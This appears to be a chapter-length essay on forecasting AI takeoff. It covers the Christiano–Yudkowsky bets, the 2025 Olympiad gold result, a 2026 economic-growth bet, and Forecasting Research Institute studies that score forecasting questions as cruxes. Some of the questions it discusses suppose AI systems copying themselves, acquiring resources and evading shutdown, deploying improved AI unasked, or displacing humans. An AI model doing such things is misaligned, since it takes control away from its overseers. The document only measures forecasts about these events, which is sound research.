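The first candidate for a bet was Codex, an OpenAI model that writes computer code. In the September log by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano forecast that Codex's revenue would climb quickly to some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky had no forecast. He said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He offered to bet against Christiano's forecast, on "literally anything else but that". Christiano declined because they disagreed only about sudden jumps in value, and a product that simply failed would surprise him no more than it would surprise Yudkowsky.

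Yudkowsky then suggested that Christiano should win if revenue followed a smooth exponential, Yudkowsky should win if it was jumpier, and neither should win if Codex stagnated. But they couldn't define how jumpy it had to be. Christiano later found a workable definition for a similar question about machine translation. He predicted that most of the growth in its value, measured on a logarithmic scale, would come in years when the value less than tripled. Three yearly doublings from $10 million to $80 million would fit this prediction, but two flat years followed by an eightfold jump would not. By then, though, Yudkowsky clearly didn't want to bet on income. He could imagine large jumps in how many people used translation software while competition kept the revenue small.

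On 14 September, Christiano proposed a bet that world output would grow by 10% in some year "before doom". He thought this very likely. Yudkowsky thought it would be very hard, unless somebody used a language model to flood Twitter with persuasive messages in favour of building houses. They disagreed about a number that statisticians publish every year, and 10% would stand out because world growth had been 3–4% a year since 2010. Yudkowsky asked to exclude any year in which output grew by 10% only because the world was recovering from a pandemic year with no growth, and Christiano agreed.

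Yudkowsky and Christiano couldn't work out when Yudkowsky would collect on a bet. Christiano would win as soon as output grew by 10%, but Yudkowsky would win only when the world ended without that growth, since until then it might still come. Yudkowsky asked whether they could observe anything earlier that sounded like his view. Christiano suggested AI running into obstacles on the way to human level, or a sudden jump in a field that people cared about, but he knew Yudkowsky didn't expect many such jumps. Yudkowsky saw some small value in Christiano declaring him right six months before the world ended. They ended the night without a bet, and Christiano thought they should wait to settle the terms until Yudkowsky had some way to come out ahead.

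A bet on Christiano's forecast of trillions of dollars in AI investment had the same flaw. Yudkowsky said his view came close to ruling this out, and asked for something earlier to bet on. Christiano could offer only a steady rise in the value of AI and investment in it. Yudkowsky could accept years of that and still expect a sudden takeoff at the end.

Christiano also predicted that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose its roughly tenfold markup on AI chips and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He admitted that acting on the same idea had cost him over the previous year, when Nvidia rose 70% and the chip companies he had moved his money into rose 50%. Yudkowsky thought readers should be impressed if the prediction came true, but he had no opposing prediction, so Christiano was betting only against the stock market.

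Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) tried questions about 2024 in their November log. Yudkowsky thought that existing techniques ought to allow far better machine translation and that few people were seriously looking for it. Christiano's median forecast was also optimistic. He expected software that translated text in real time about as well as a good bilingual speaker typing as fast as possible, with Google in the lead and the whole business earning tens of millions of dollars a year. Yudkowsky agreed that it wouldn't be very profitable, so they had nothing to bet on. He had already complained that he couldn't find any upcoming event on which Christiano would hold a firm view.

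Yudkowsky did concede one point that month, over EfficientZero, an Atari-playing program that he had first taken as refuting Christiano's view. The improvement turned out to be about fourfold, and Yudkowsky agreed that this was ordinary progress. Christiano argued that he should get credit whenever something looked boring, since he gave boring outcomes a higher probability, and Yudkowsky replied, "you win a Bayes point". But nobody could say how large the point was, because neither man had stated a probability beforehand. They hadn't stated a threshold either, and Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had assumed that the dispute was about an improvement of a hundredfold or so. He wondered why the discussion hadn't stopped once the figure turned out to be four.

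Yudkowsky explained in one of the comment threads why he and Christiano have trouble finding predictions to bet on. They disagree about how the world ends, but both extrapolate trends while there are trends to extrapolate, so they expect much the same in the years before takeoff. Neither gains anything by betting on an event to which both give the same probability.

Christiano wanted to score the small differences that remained between their forecasts. If he gave a surprising event a 5% chance and Yudkowsky gave it 20%, Christiano would gain log₂(95/80), about a quarter of a bit, each time such an event didn't happen. After five of these, he would be 1.2 bits ahead. A single surprise would give Yudkowsky 2 bits, so if one of the five events happened, he would finish about 1 bit ahead. This method could have produced a score within a year or two, but it required a list of events and a probability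 from each of them for every event, and Yudkowsky seldom gave numbers.

### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for school students with six problems. In November 2021 Christiano, who had been at the 2008 contest, guessed that an AI was well over five years away from a gold medal, and gave a 4% chance of one by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky thought that AI had a lot of untapped potential for proving theorems. When a commenter mentioned that the forecasting site Metaculus gave about 8%, Yudkowsky doubled it and said at least 16%. Christiano then looked through some recent contests, noticed that solving four of the six problems is sometimes enough for gold, and raised his own figure to 8%.

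Christiano set out the terms of his bet with Yudkowsky in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (February 2022). Yudkowsky would win if an AI built before the contest earned a gold medal, under the time limits, at any International Mathematical Olympiad from 2022 to 2025. Silver or bronze would earn him nothing. Christiano later emailed him and treated Yudkowsky's estimate of "at least 16%" as exactly 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests, but Yudkowsky never gave a figure for that.

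They bet credit instead of money. The credit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two men gave to the actual outcome.

| Outcome | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | log₂(16/8) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano |

Christiano first wrote that a gold medal would be one bit of evidence for Yudkowsky, so anyone who had trusted the two men equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If there was no gold medal, he wrote, they should trust Christiano 1.1 times as much. A commenter thought 1.05 and 1.005 were more sensible, given how little effort either man had put in. Christiano moved his figures to a footnote and agreed that neither of them had particularly careful views.

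Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky could have expected to gain much credit from the bet. By his own probabilities, Christiano should have expected to gain 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits. Yudkowsky should have expected to gain about 0.05 bits by his. Either would have needed twenty or more independent bets like this to expect a gain of one bit.

Christiano also wrote down how a gold medal would change his other views. His credence in a fast takeoff would rise from 30% to perhaps 50%, because a medal would suggest that takeoff depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on a slow, smooth scaling-up of models. His credence in transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to about 40%. His expected credence in a fast takeoff after the result had to equal the 30% he started with. Since he gave a medal an 8% chance, the lack of one should have lowered that credence to (0.30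 − 0.08 × 0.50) / 0.92, or about 28%. Three and a half years without a medal would therefore have moved him less than two points towards a slow takeoff.

In the same post, Christiano warned that the bet was mostly a test of one of his intuitions about a field he had never worked in. It had little to do with deep facts about intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods of proving theorems. They had almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had worked on the problem, so a jump wouldn't contradict his view that progress in crowded fields is smooth. Theorem-proving also didn't matter enough commercially to test his forecasts about investment. He would have preferred a bet in which Yudkowsky held the more unusual opinion and Christiano's own probability was nearer 50%. A commenter thought most people in deep learning would give a probability above 16%, which made Christiano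 uneasy.

The warning fits poorly with a 20-point rise in his credence in fast takeoff. Going from 30% to 50% is a change of 1.2 bits, and it implies he thought a gold medal was about 13% likely if takeoff would be fast and 6% likely if slow. He gave only a brief reason for such a large difference. An organiser who sees numbers like these should ask for the reasoning before the result is known.

### The gold medals of 2025

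In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved the first five of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, scoring 35 out of 42 points, exactly the threshold for gold. According to the announcement reprinted in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), OpenAI's model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that three former medallists graded OpenAI's answers and that the Olympiad's president confirmed Google's score. In 2024 Google scored 28 points with a more specialised system that took longer than the contest allows.

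The result came much earlier than most forecasters had expected when the bet began. In July 2021 the median forecast for an AI gold medal was 2043. It moved to 2029 a year later and to 2026 by July 2024. Yudkowsky had given the result a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so both had thought it unlikely.

The bet could have led to a dispute over test conditions. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that the same students would get very different results if their team leader gave them several days, reworded the problems, let them work together, submitted only the best answer, or quietly withdrew if nobody succeeded. Christiano had dealt with most of this before the contest by posting detailed rules on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold that traders had set up around the bet. The AI had to finish each day's problems in four and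 a half hours and submit one proof per problem, with no partial credit. A company couldn't run a hundred systems and report the one that succeeded, or adjust its system after seeing the problems. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and he would count a success by any company, however many others had failed.

Traders still disagreed about whether an AI that solved the problems in autumn 2025 would count. Yudkowsky had written of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while Christiano's terms required an AI built before the contest. Christiano said that he would have given the looser version 10% instead of 8%, and that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on it, the two of them had been predicting different events. The July results made this unimportant. A commenter under Christiano's post later wrote that the market had resolved to yes "with Paul confirming",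 but didn't mention whether Christiano had also raised his credence in a fast takeoff to 50%.

Christiano had already explained on Manifold why he had been so doubtful. He thought he had made the classic mistake of overestimating how hard tasks in his own field are for machines, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the topic on which they disagreed most. He had corrected most of this in 2021 by looking at past problems, before any AI progress, so he didn't regard it as an error about AI. He put public progress in AI mathematics since then near the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He had thought the most likely route to gold was a traditional theorem prover in a lucky year when solving four problems was enough. He had also thought a language model very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems, and the sixth problem, which went unsolved, was one of these. It was also the hardest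 by his definition, so the medals didn't contradict his separate 4% forecast for the hardest problem.

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains why the medals revealed so little about new abilities. The US team's coach, Evan Chen, gave the five problems that the models solved difficulty ratings between 5 and 25, and rated the sixth 50. Only one other year since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower. AI had already solved problems harder than these five, including one rated 30 from a US contest that spring and one rated 40 from the 2024 Olympiad. Epoch AI thought the real achievement was reliability, because each model had one submission per problem and produced five complete proofs. Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) had set out what different results would mean, and warned that results that attract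 attention may show nothing new.

Christiano foresaw the problem in 2022. He wrote that with four contests to choose from, one was fairly likely to be easy for machines, and that this accounted for most of the chance of a gold medal. If Epoch AI is right, the medals were a small step beyond what AI could already do, which is the kind of progress Christiano expects of AI in general. In that case, Yudkowsky won because the steps came sooner than Christiano had thought, not because progress had jumped.

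Suppose a reader averages Christiano's 30% credence in fast takeoff with an opponent's 90% and gets 60%. After the medal, doubling the opponent's weight would raise the average to 70%, while multiplying that weight by the commenter's 1.05 would raise it to just under 61%. The lower figure is more reasonable, because the bet was between two quick judgements about Olympiad problems, and being right about those is weak evidence of being right about takeoff.

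### The 2026 growth bet

The Olympiad bet was partly a fallback. Yudkowsky commented that they had reached it only after he had named several events that he thought were more likely if Christiano was right than if he was. These were world output doubling over four years before the end, somebody spending $10 trillion on training a single model, and ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers, and thought a $10 trillion model would come only after humanity had faced the main danger from AI. He suggested less extreme versions, such as training runs costing $1 billion, and remarked that events usually weaken a worldview a little rather than falsify it.

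In a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano offered a bet on economic growth. He gave a 25% chance to four consecutive years of more than 10% real growth before 2045, provided both men felt that automation was the cause. Yudkowsky would win once the end of the world looked too close to leave time for four such years, for example if growth jumped from under 10% to 50% in a single year. Christiano found these terms unsatisfying because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending. They don't seem to have agreed on terms.

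In August 2026 other people bet on economic growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records the terms, which the parties negotiated on X after a proposal from the economist Benjamin Moll. The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak, meaning the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier.

| Fast growth | Stake | No fast growth | Stake |
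|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill, a philosopher | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | Total | $240,000 |

Someone on the fast-growth side who gives the event a probability *p* expects to gain 240*p* − 60(1 − *p*) thousand dollars in total. This is zero at *p* = 20%, so anyone above 20% should prefer the fast-growth side and anyone below it should prefer the other side. MacAskill might accept these stakes at 25% or at 90%, so nobody can calculate his credit in bits from the stakes alone, as they could for Christiano and Yudkowsky.

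The peak-relative clause addresses most of the worry Yudkowsky raised in 2021. Suppose output per person is 100, falls to 90 in a recession and recovers to 105 a year later. That is 17% growth in a year, which is above the threshold, but output is only 5% above the old peak, so the fast-growth side doesn't win. The clause wouldn't exclude the exact case Yudkowsky described, in which a year without growth comes before the rebound. If output is 100, 100 and 110 in successive years, it grows by 10% whether measured from the previous year or the old peak. The 15% threshold excludes such rebounds, since an economy that usually grows by 2% a year would need only about 4% growth to make up for a flat year.

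The other terms prevent several disputes that never came up between the two men. The parties use one official data series and wait for a later estimate if growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%. They adjust the payments for inflation. If official statistics ever include AI systems in the population, the parties will still divide output by the number of humans.

The bet is still a poor test of takeoff speed, because people with very different views would take the same side.

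| View | A 15% year by the end of 2033? | Side to take |
|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff, well under way by 2033 | Likely | Fast growth |
| Slow takeoff, after 2033 | No | No fast growth |
| Fast takeoff as Yudkowsky describes it | No | No fast growth |
| No takeoff | No | No fast growth |

People who believe in a *slow* takeoff are the natural ones to bet on fast growth, provided they expect it soon. If fast growth hasn't come by 2034, that won't distinguish between the other three views. Fast growth would be more informative, because Yudkowsky said in 2021 that 10% growth clearly due to AI would sound much more like Christiano's story than his own. But the terms don't require AI to be the cause, as Christiano's 2022 offer did, and they cover only the United States. The threshold is also much lower than the one in Christiano's doubling test, because an economy growing by 15% a year takes about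 five years to double.

The parties put no money in escrow and rely on one another's reputations. This avoids a problem with the Olympiad market, where one trader complained that play money was locked up for years. But no one has solved how to settle the bets after a catastrophe. If AI kills everyone, nobody pays. If it wrecks the economy and leaves survivors, those who bet against fast growth win, even though they may have been badly wrong about AI.

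One solution is for the doubter to pay first. Suppose a pessimist gives a 50% chance that nobody will be alive in 2034. The doubter pays $100 now, and the pessimist promises to pay back $150 in 2034, adjusted for inflation, if they are both still alive. The pessimist expects to repay $75, while the doubter, who is almost sure of surviving, expects to receive nearly $150. The pessimist gets the money before any disaster, which the 2021 growth bet couldn't offer Yudkowsky. However, this bet tests when disaster comes and gives little evidence about how fast the takeoff is, so it has to accompany a bet on what happens beforehand.

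### A checklist for writing a takeoff bet

1. Ask both people privately for a probability on each candidate event, and write it down even if they are also betting money.
2. Choose the events on which they differ most. If one gives 25% and the other 75%, each expects to gain about 0.8 bits, roughly twenty times what Christiano expected from the Olympiad bet.
3. Check that each side can win before the end of the world, on a date when winning would still be useful. If one side can't, let that side have the money first or find another event.
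4. Ask each person for their credence in a fast takeoff after every possible result, and why. If the credences don't average out to the current one, ask them to revise the numbers. If they barely move, the bet is about something else.
5. List the views that would lead someone to take each side. If believers in fast and slow takeoff end up together, add a second event that separates them.
6. Pick a published figure or name a judge, then test the wording on awkward cases such as a recession rebound, a revised statistic or growth that AI didn't cause.
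7. Write one deadline, in one form of words, and have both people accept it in writing. "By the end of 2025" and "built before the contest" are different bets.
8. For a test of ability, specify the time allowed, the tools, the help from humans, the number of attempts and who does the grading.
9. Say beforehand what a near miss means, such as a silver medal or 12% growth.
10. Make several small bets on unrelated events, because a single result depends too much on luck, including how hard that year's problems happen to be.
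11. Agree on who pays whom and when, and on what happens if someone dies, can't pay or disputes the result.
12. Have both people promise to publish their new credence in a fast takeoff once the bet is settled, so that readers can compare it with what they said they would do.

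## Score each crux before relying on it

For the betting checklist, each person states how their main credence would change after every possible result. People can use the same numbers to rank questions before spending time or betting money on them. The most thorough attempt to rank cruxes this way dealt with the risk of an AI catastrophe, not the speed of takeoff. It followed a tournament in which people argued for four months and hardly changed their views.

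### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Eighty were superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments, and 89 were experts. They deliberated in four stages, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Ordinary tournaments reward only accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that this works poorly for existential risk, because feedback is slow and good near-term proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

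The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The experts' odds were about eight times as high, a gap of 3 bits. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. The people most worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were about its long-run risks, so some of them misjudged the size of the disagreement.

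By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* compared those answers with the forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The figures below are the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
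|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, the experts would gain about 6 bits under the credit rule that Christiano and Yudkowsky used for their Olympiad bet. The results aren't independent, because language models produced all four. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions, and individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend.

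The Forecasting Research Institute also found no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimate of long-run risk, so an organiser can't yet settle the larger argument by finding out who forecasts better in the short run. The institute's researchers had chosen the tournament's questions without asking participants which answers would change their minds.

### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

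In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller study in which participants had to find those questions. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited eleven "sceptics" and eleven "concerned" people (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the 2022 tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended the first of them.

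The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant extinction, or a collapse that left either world output under $1 trillion a year or the population under a million for at least a million years. For eight weeks the participants worked on it in several ways:

- They argued on a private forum, where moderators opened threads on the main points of disagreement and stepped in when people became combative.
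- Every two weeks, each sceptic had a one-hour video call with a concerned participant. Each summarised the other's view, and then they looked for cruxes together.
- The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks the organisers turned about eleven of the best into forecasting questions, and everyone spent around ten minutes on each. There were 33 of these "flash" questions.
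- The most promising ideas became four longer questions, on which participants spent about an hour each.

The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Afterwards, the two groups' medians had barely changed.

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Median sceptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |
| Gap in points | 24.9 | 19.9 |
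| Gap in bits | 8.4 | 7.7 |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three cited the attention AI had started getting from policymakers and the public after GPT-4 was released, just before the study. One had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived, another now thought it more likely that AI would take over without causing a catastrophe as the study defined it, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typo. Most of the narrowing between the two groups probably came from the news. In other sciences, about 34% of people asked about their adversarial collaborations reported a change of belief, according to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*.

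### Four explanations for the disagreement

The organisers had four hypotheses about why the groups disagreed.

| Hypothesis | Verdict |
|---|---|
| They hadn't engaged enough, the participants weren't good enough, or they misunderstood each other | Evidence against |
| They expected different things to happen by 2030 | Explains little |
| They expected different things in the longer run | Substantial evidence for |
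| They had different worldviews that went beyond AI | Many signs of it, but no direct test |

Scott Alexander and other readers proposed the first hypothesis after the 2022 tournament, in which many participants had apparently never encountered the main arguments about AI. In the 2023 study, everyone spent at least 25 hours on the subject. In a final survey, both groups listed the best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. Sceptics cited the difficulty of killing everyone and the number of things that would have to go wrong, and the concerned participants attributed the same two points to them. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against the first hypothesis "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion.

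"Moderate" fits better. The organisers compared the lists themselves, and nobody asked the concerned participants to grade the sceptics' summaries, as an ideological Turing test would require. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first argument, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics omitted this even though it is the reverse of their own leading argument. Three concerned participants were also dissatisfied with the sceptics as a group, and some people on both sides thought the other side had misunderstood them.

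The organisers also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these over the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. The two groups differed mainly over when it would happen. The concerned group gave 35% to a bad outcome before 2100, 3% to one in the following century and 1% to one after that. The sceptics gave 7.6%, 12% and 20% for the same periods. These are medians of separate answers, so they don't add up exactly. Several sceptics considered their own low estimates worryingly high, and one said that a 1% risk and a 25% risk should lead to the same policies.

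The evidence for different worldviews comes from how participants argued. The sceptics usually started from the fact that the world changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. Hanson and Yudkowsky got stuck at a similar point in their 2008 argument.

### Value of information

The second hypothesis needed a way to measure how much a question matters. Rosenberg and colleagues used two scores. The value of information (VOI) is how much the answer to a question is expected to change one person's credence. Call the main claim U and the possible crux C. Then

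VOI = P(C) × KL(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × KL(P(U | not C), P(U)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are:

KL(a, b) = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

If the right probability of an event is *a*, KL(a, b) is how much more credit someone who says *a* can expect to earn than someone who says *b* under the log rule of the Olympiad bet. The organisers chose a logarithmic measure because many estimates were close to 0%.

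One example is an imaginary forecaster called Alice, who gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. She also gives a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happened, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%.

1. Her credences have to average out to 20%, so without such behaviour she must fall to (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%.
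2. Moving from 20% to 28% is worth KL(0.28, 0.20) = 0.0265 bits.
3. Moving from 20% to 15.7% is worth KL(0.157, 0.20) = 0.0088 bits.
4. Her VOI is 0.35 × 0.0265 + 0.65 × 0.0088 = 0.015 bits.

This number means little by itself, so the organisers divide it by the most that any question could be worth to Alice. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) + 0.8 × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.72 bits. Her question is worth 2.1% of that, which was a good score in this study. (The organisers use logarithms in base 10 and get a VOI of 0.0045, but the percentage is the same in any base.) An answer would move her by four to eight points, which settles only a small part of her uncertainty.

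A dramatic question can have low VOI and so be a poor crux. If AIs killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the median sceptic put the chance of such incidents at only about 0.25%, so the question ranked low. The organisers call events like this "red flags" and reserve "crux" for questions that matter on average.

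### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative to both people and still leave them as far apart as before. The value of discrimination (VOD) measures how much its answer is expected to narrow the gap between them. For two credences *p* and *q*, the disagreement is

D = (p − q) × (log-odds of p − log-odds of q).

This is the gap in points, written as a fraction, multiplied by the gap in bits. It equals KL(p, q) + KL(q, p), which is what each person would gain by adopting the other's forecast if the other were right. Then

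VOD = D now − [w × D if C + (1 − w) × D if not C].

The weight *w* is a joint probability for C, which the organisers calculate by taking the geometric mean of the two people's odds on C and converting the result to a probability. They call the question a convergent crux when VOD is positive and a divergent crux when it is negative.

The best convergent crux in the study was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can work out how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The organisers scored every question for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The median pair on this question, under aliases, were the sceptic Blake, who gave such a finding a 15% chance, and the concerned participant Yael, who gave it 31.5%.

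| | Blake | Yael | Gap in points | Gap in bits | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 | 7.2 | 1.64 |
| METR finds the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 | 7.6 | 2.31 |
| METR doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 | 6.9 | 1.33 |

Blake's odds on the finding are 0.176 and Yael's are 0.460. The geometric mean is 0.285, which makes *w* 22.2%. The expected disagreement is 0.222 × 2.31 + 0.778 × 1.33 = 1.55, so VOD is about 0.09 bits, or roughly 5% of their current disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues give 5.35%. They also say the gap would shrink from 22.7 to 21.48 points, which is the same 5.35% reduction. Averaging the two possible gaps directly gives 21.7 points. Either way, one of the study's best questions is expected to bring Blake and Yael about one point closer.

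### Why the best crux closes so little

Most of the 5% comes from one person's movement. Blake ends up at about 0.2% whatever METR finds, partly because someone whose credence is 0.1% can't expect to move far. If they had more than a 10% chance of ending up above 1%, that alone would put their present credence above 0.1%. The median sceptic would react more strongly than Blake, going from 0.1% to 1% if METR found the abilities, but gave METR only a 1% chance of finding them.

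METR is more likely to find no such abilities, which would mainly affect the concerned side. The median concerned participant's estimate would then fall from 25% to 22.8%, after some years of progress without those abilities appearing.

Blake and Yael would also move in the same direction whichever answer comes, because they agree that the finding would be bad news. Like Carla and Dev, they would end up about as far apart as they began, with the gap going from 7.2 bits to 7.1 on average.

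The 5% also depends on whose probability goes into the average. Using Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap is 22.7 points, the same as now, because Yael can't expect to move on average and Blake hardly moves. Using Blake's 15%, it is 20.9 points, so Blake expects Yael to move partway toward Blake's view. The joint weight gives a figure between the two.

A question scores much better when the two people disagree strongly about its answer, because the answer will then teach one of them a great deal. The sceptic Flint gave the METR finding a 1% chance and the concerned participant Riley gave it 55%, so for them the same question would remove 23% of the disagreement. Riley's forecast would fall from 30% to 24% if METR found nothing. The claim about chips that Ines and Rolf tested would score about 54%, since one gave it 90% and the other 10%. That example is invented, and no question in the real study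 came near that score for the median pair.

An organiser should therefore score questions for the people taking part rather than use the best one from a published list. The METR question, counting its flash and longer versions together, was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs. For many other pairs it made no difference, and for a few it would widen the gap between the two people.

Even ten weak cruxes can leave most of a disagreement in place. If they were independent and each closed 5% of whatever disagreement remained, 60% of it would be left. The real questions aren't independent, because if METR finds dangerous abilities, AI can probably also write and deploy better AI. The organisers didn't ask how people would update on several results at once, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement the whole set would close.

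### Which questions scored well

The table gives some of the results. VOI is a question's value to a person as a percentage of the most that any question could be worth to them, and VOD is the percentage of a pair's disagreement that the answer would remove. Both figures are medians. All the questions are due to resolve by 2030 except the one on world growth.

| Question | Probability: sceptics / concerned | VOI: sceptics / concerned | VOD |
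|---|---|---|---|
| METR finds that AI can copy itself, get resources and evade shutdown | 1% / 25% | 0.90% / 1.35% | +5.35% |
| An AI, unasked, writes and deploys software that is better at writing AI | 2% / 10% | 0.03% / 0.40% | +1.58% |
| The computing power needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold within a month | 2% / 15% | 0.00% / 0.06% | +1.43% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 5% / 30% | 1.15% / 0.43% | +0.57% |
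| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 10% / 25% | 0.00% / 0.00% | +0.09% |
| World output grows by over 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% / 43% | 0.02% / 8.93% | −5.34% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 3% / 20% | 0.00% / 2.43% | −10.33% |

Apart from the question about 2070, each group would learn most from a change of mind among people like itself. The best question for sceptics was about superforecasters, and the best for the concerned group was about five alignment researchers, four of whom, including Christiano and Soares, had taken part in the 2021 conversations. The median sceptic would learn nothing from those five changing their minds. If the researchers halved their estimates, Riley, who is in the concerned group, would fall from 30% to 15%, and if they didn't, Riley would rise to 33.8%. Claire, a sceptic at 0.0000001%,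 would not move in either case. Since both think the researchers will probably not change their minds, the gap between them would grow on average from 30 points to about 33. An organiser who wants convergence should leave out questions whose answers depend on one side's experts.

Some favourite topics scored zero because neither group's median participant would change their estimate at all if US growth averaged 4%, if the government required tests of AI before release, or if AI became a party-political issue. Participants thought growth of 4% wouldn't be very surprising and would be weak evidence about AI risk. Some questions failed because of their wording. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI tends to seek power and resources whatever its goals, but the answer to a question that asked for four peer-reviewed examples wouldn't change either median participant's estimate, and one of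 these two participants thought such examples would be easy to produce.

### What the study found about takeoff

The organisers didn't ask how long takeoff would last, but two of their questions come close. The first was whether AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90% probability, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%. The second was when AI will have displaced humans as the main force that determines what happens, with at least as much power over us as we had over other species in 2023. The median date was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

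If sceptics expect such capable AI before 2100 and displacement only in 2450, the gap is at least 350 years, while Christiano's slow takeoff takes a few years. His dispute with Yudkowsky would fit within the range of views the concerned group might hold, but the sceptics' timetable falls outside it. An exercise that offers only "fast" and "slow" would misdescribe the sceptics.

The comparison is rough because displacement is about power, while takeoff is about ability. An AI could become far more capable than people while people kept control of it, as several sceptics expected. The two medians may also be different people's forecasts.

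In their comments and follow-up interviews, sceptics gave several reasons for the long delay:

- Even an AI that does 95% of cognitive tasks may leave a long tail of important ones that need people, as has happened with self-driving cars.
- Power over the physical world requires robots, which may improve much more slowly than software.
- AI may run out of useful training data. Two sceptics said they would expect faster progress if AI could learn from sensory data as people do.
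- People may choose not to use very capable AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic gave this a 20.4% chance by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 4%.

The concerned participants answered that human-level AI would speed up AI research, since it could do the work faster and more cheaply than people. They also thought the AI wouldn't need robots, because it could act through computers or get people to act for it. This is the same disagreement about feedback and bottlenecks that Ines and Rolf had over chips.

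Agreement on 90% therefore settled very little about what happens next. The definition covers only cognitive tasks and leaves out up to 5% of domains, and sceptics expect a slow transition largely because of what it omits. Someone who asks only for a date for "human-level AI" can easily miss the dispute about takeoff.

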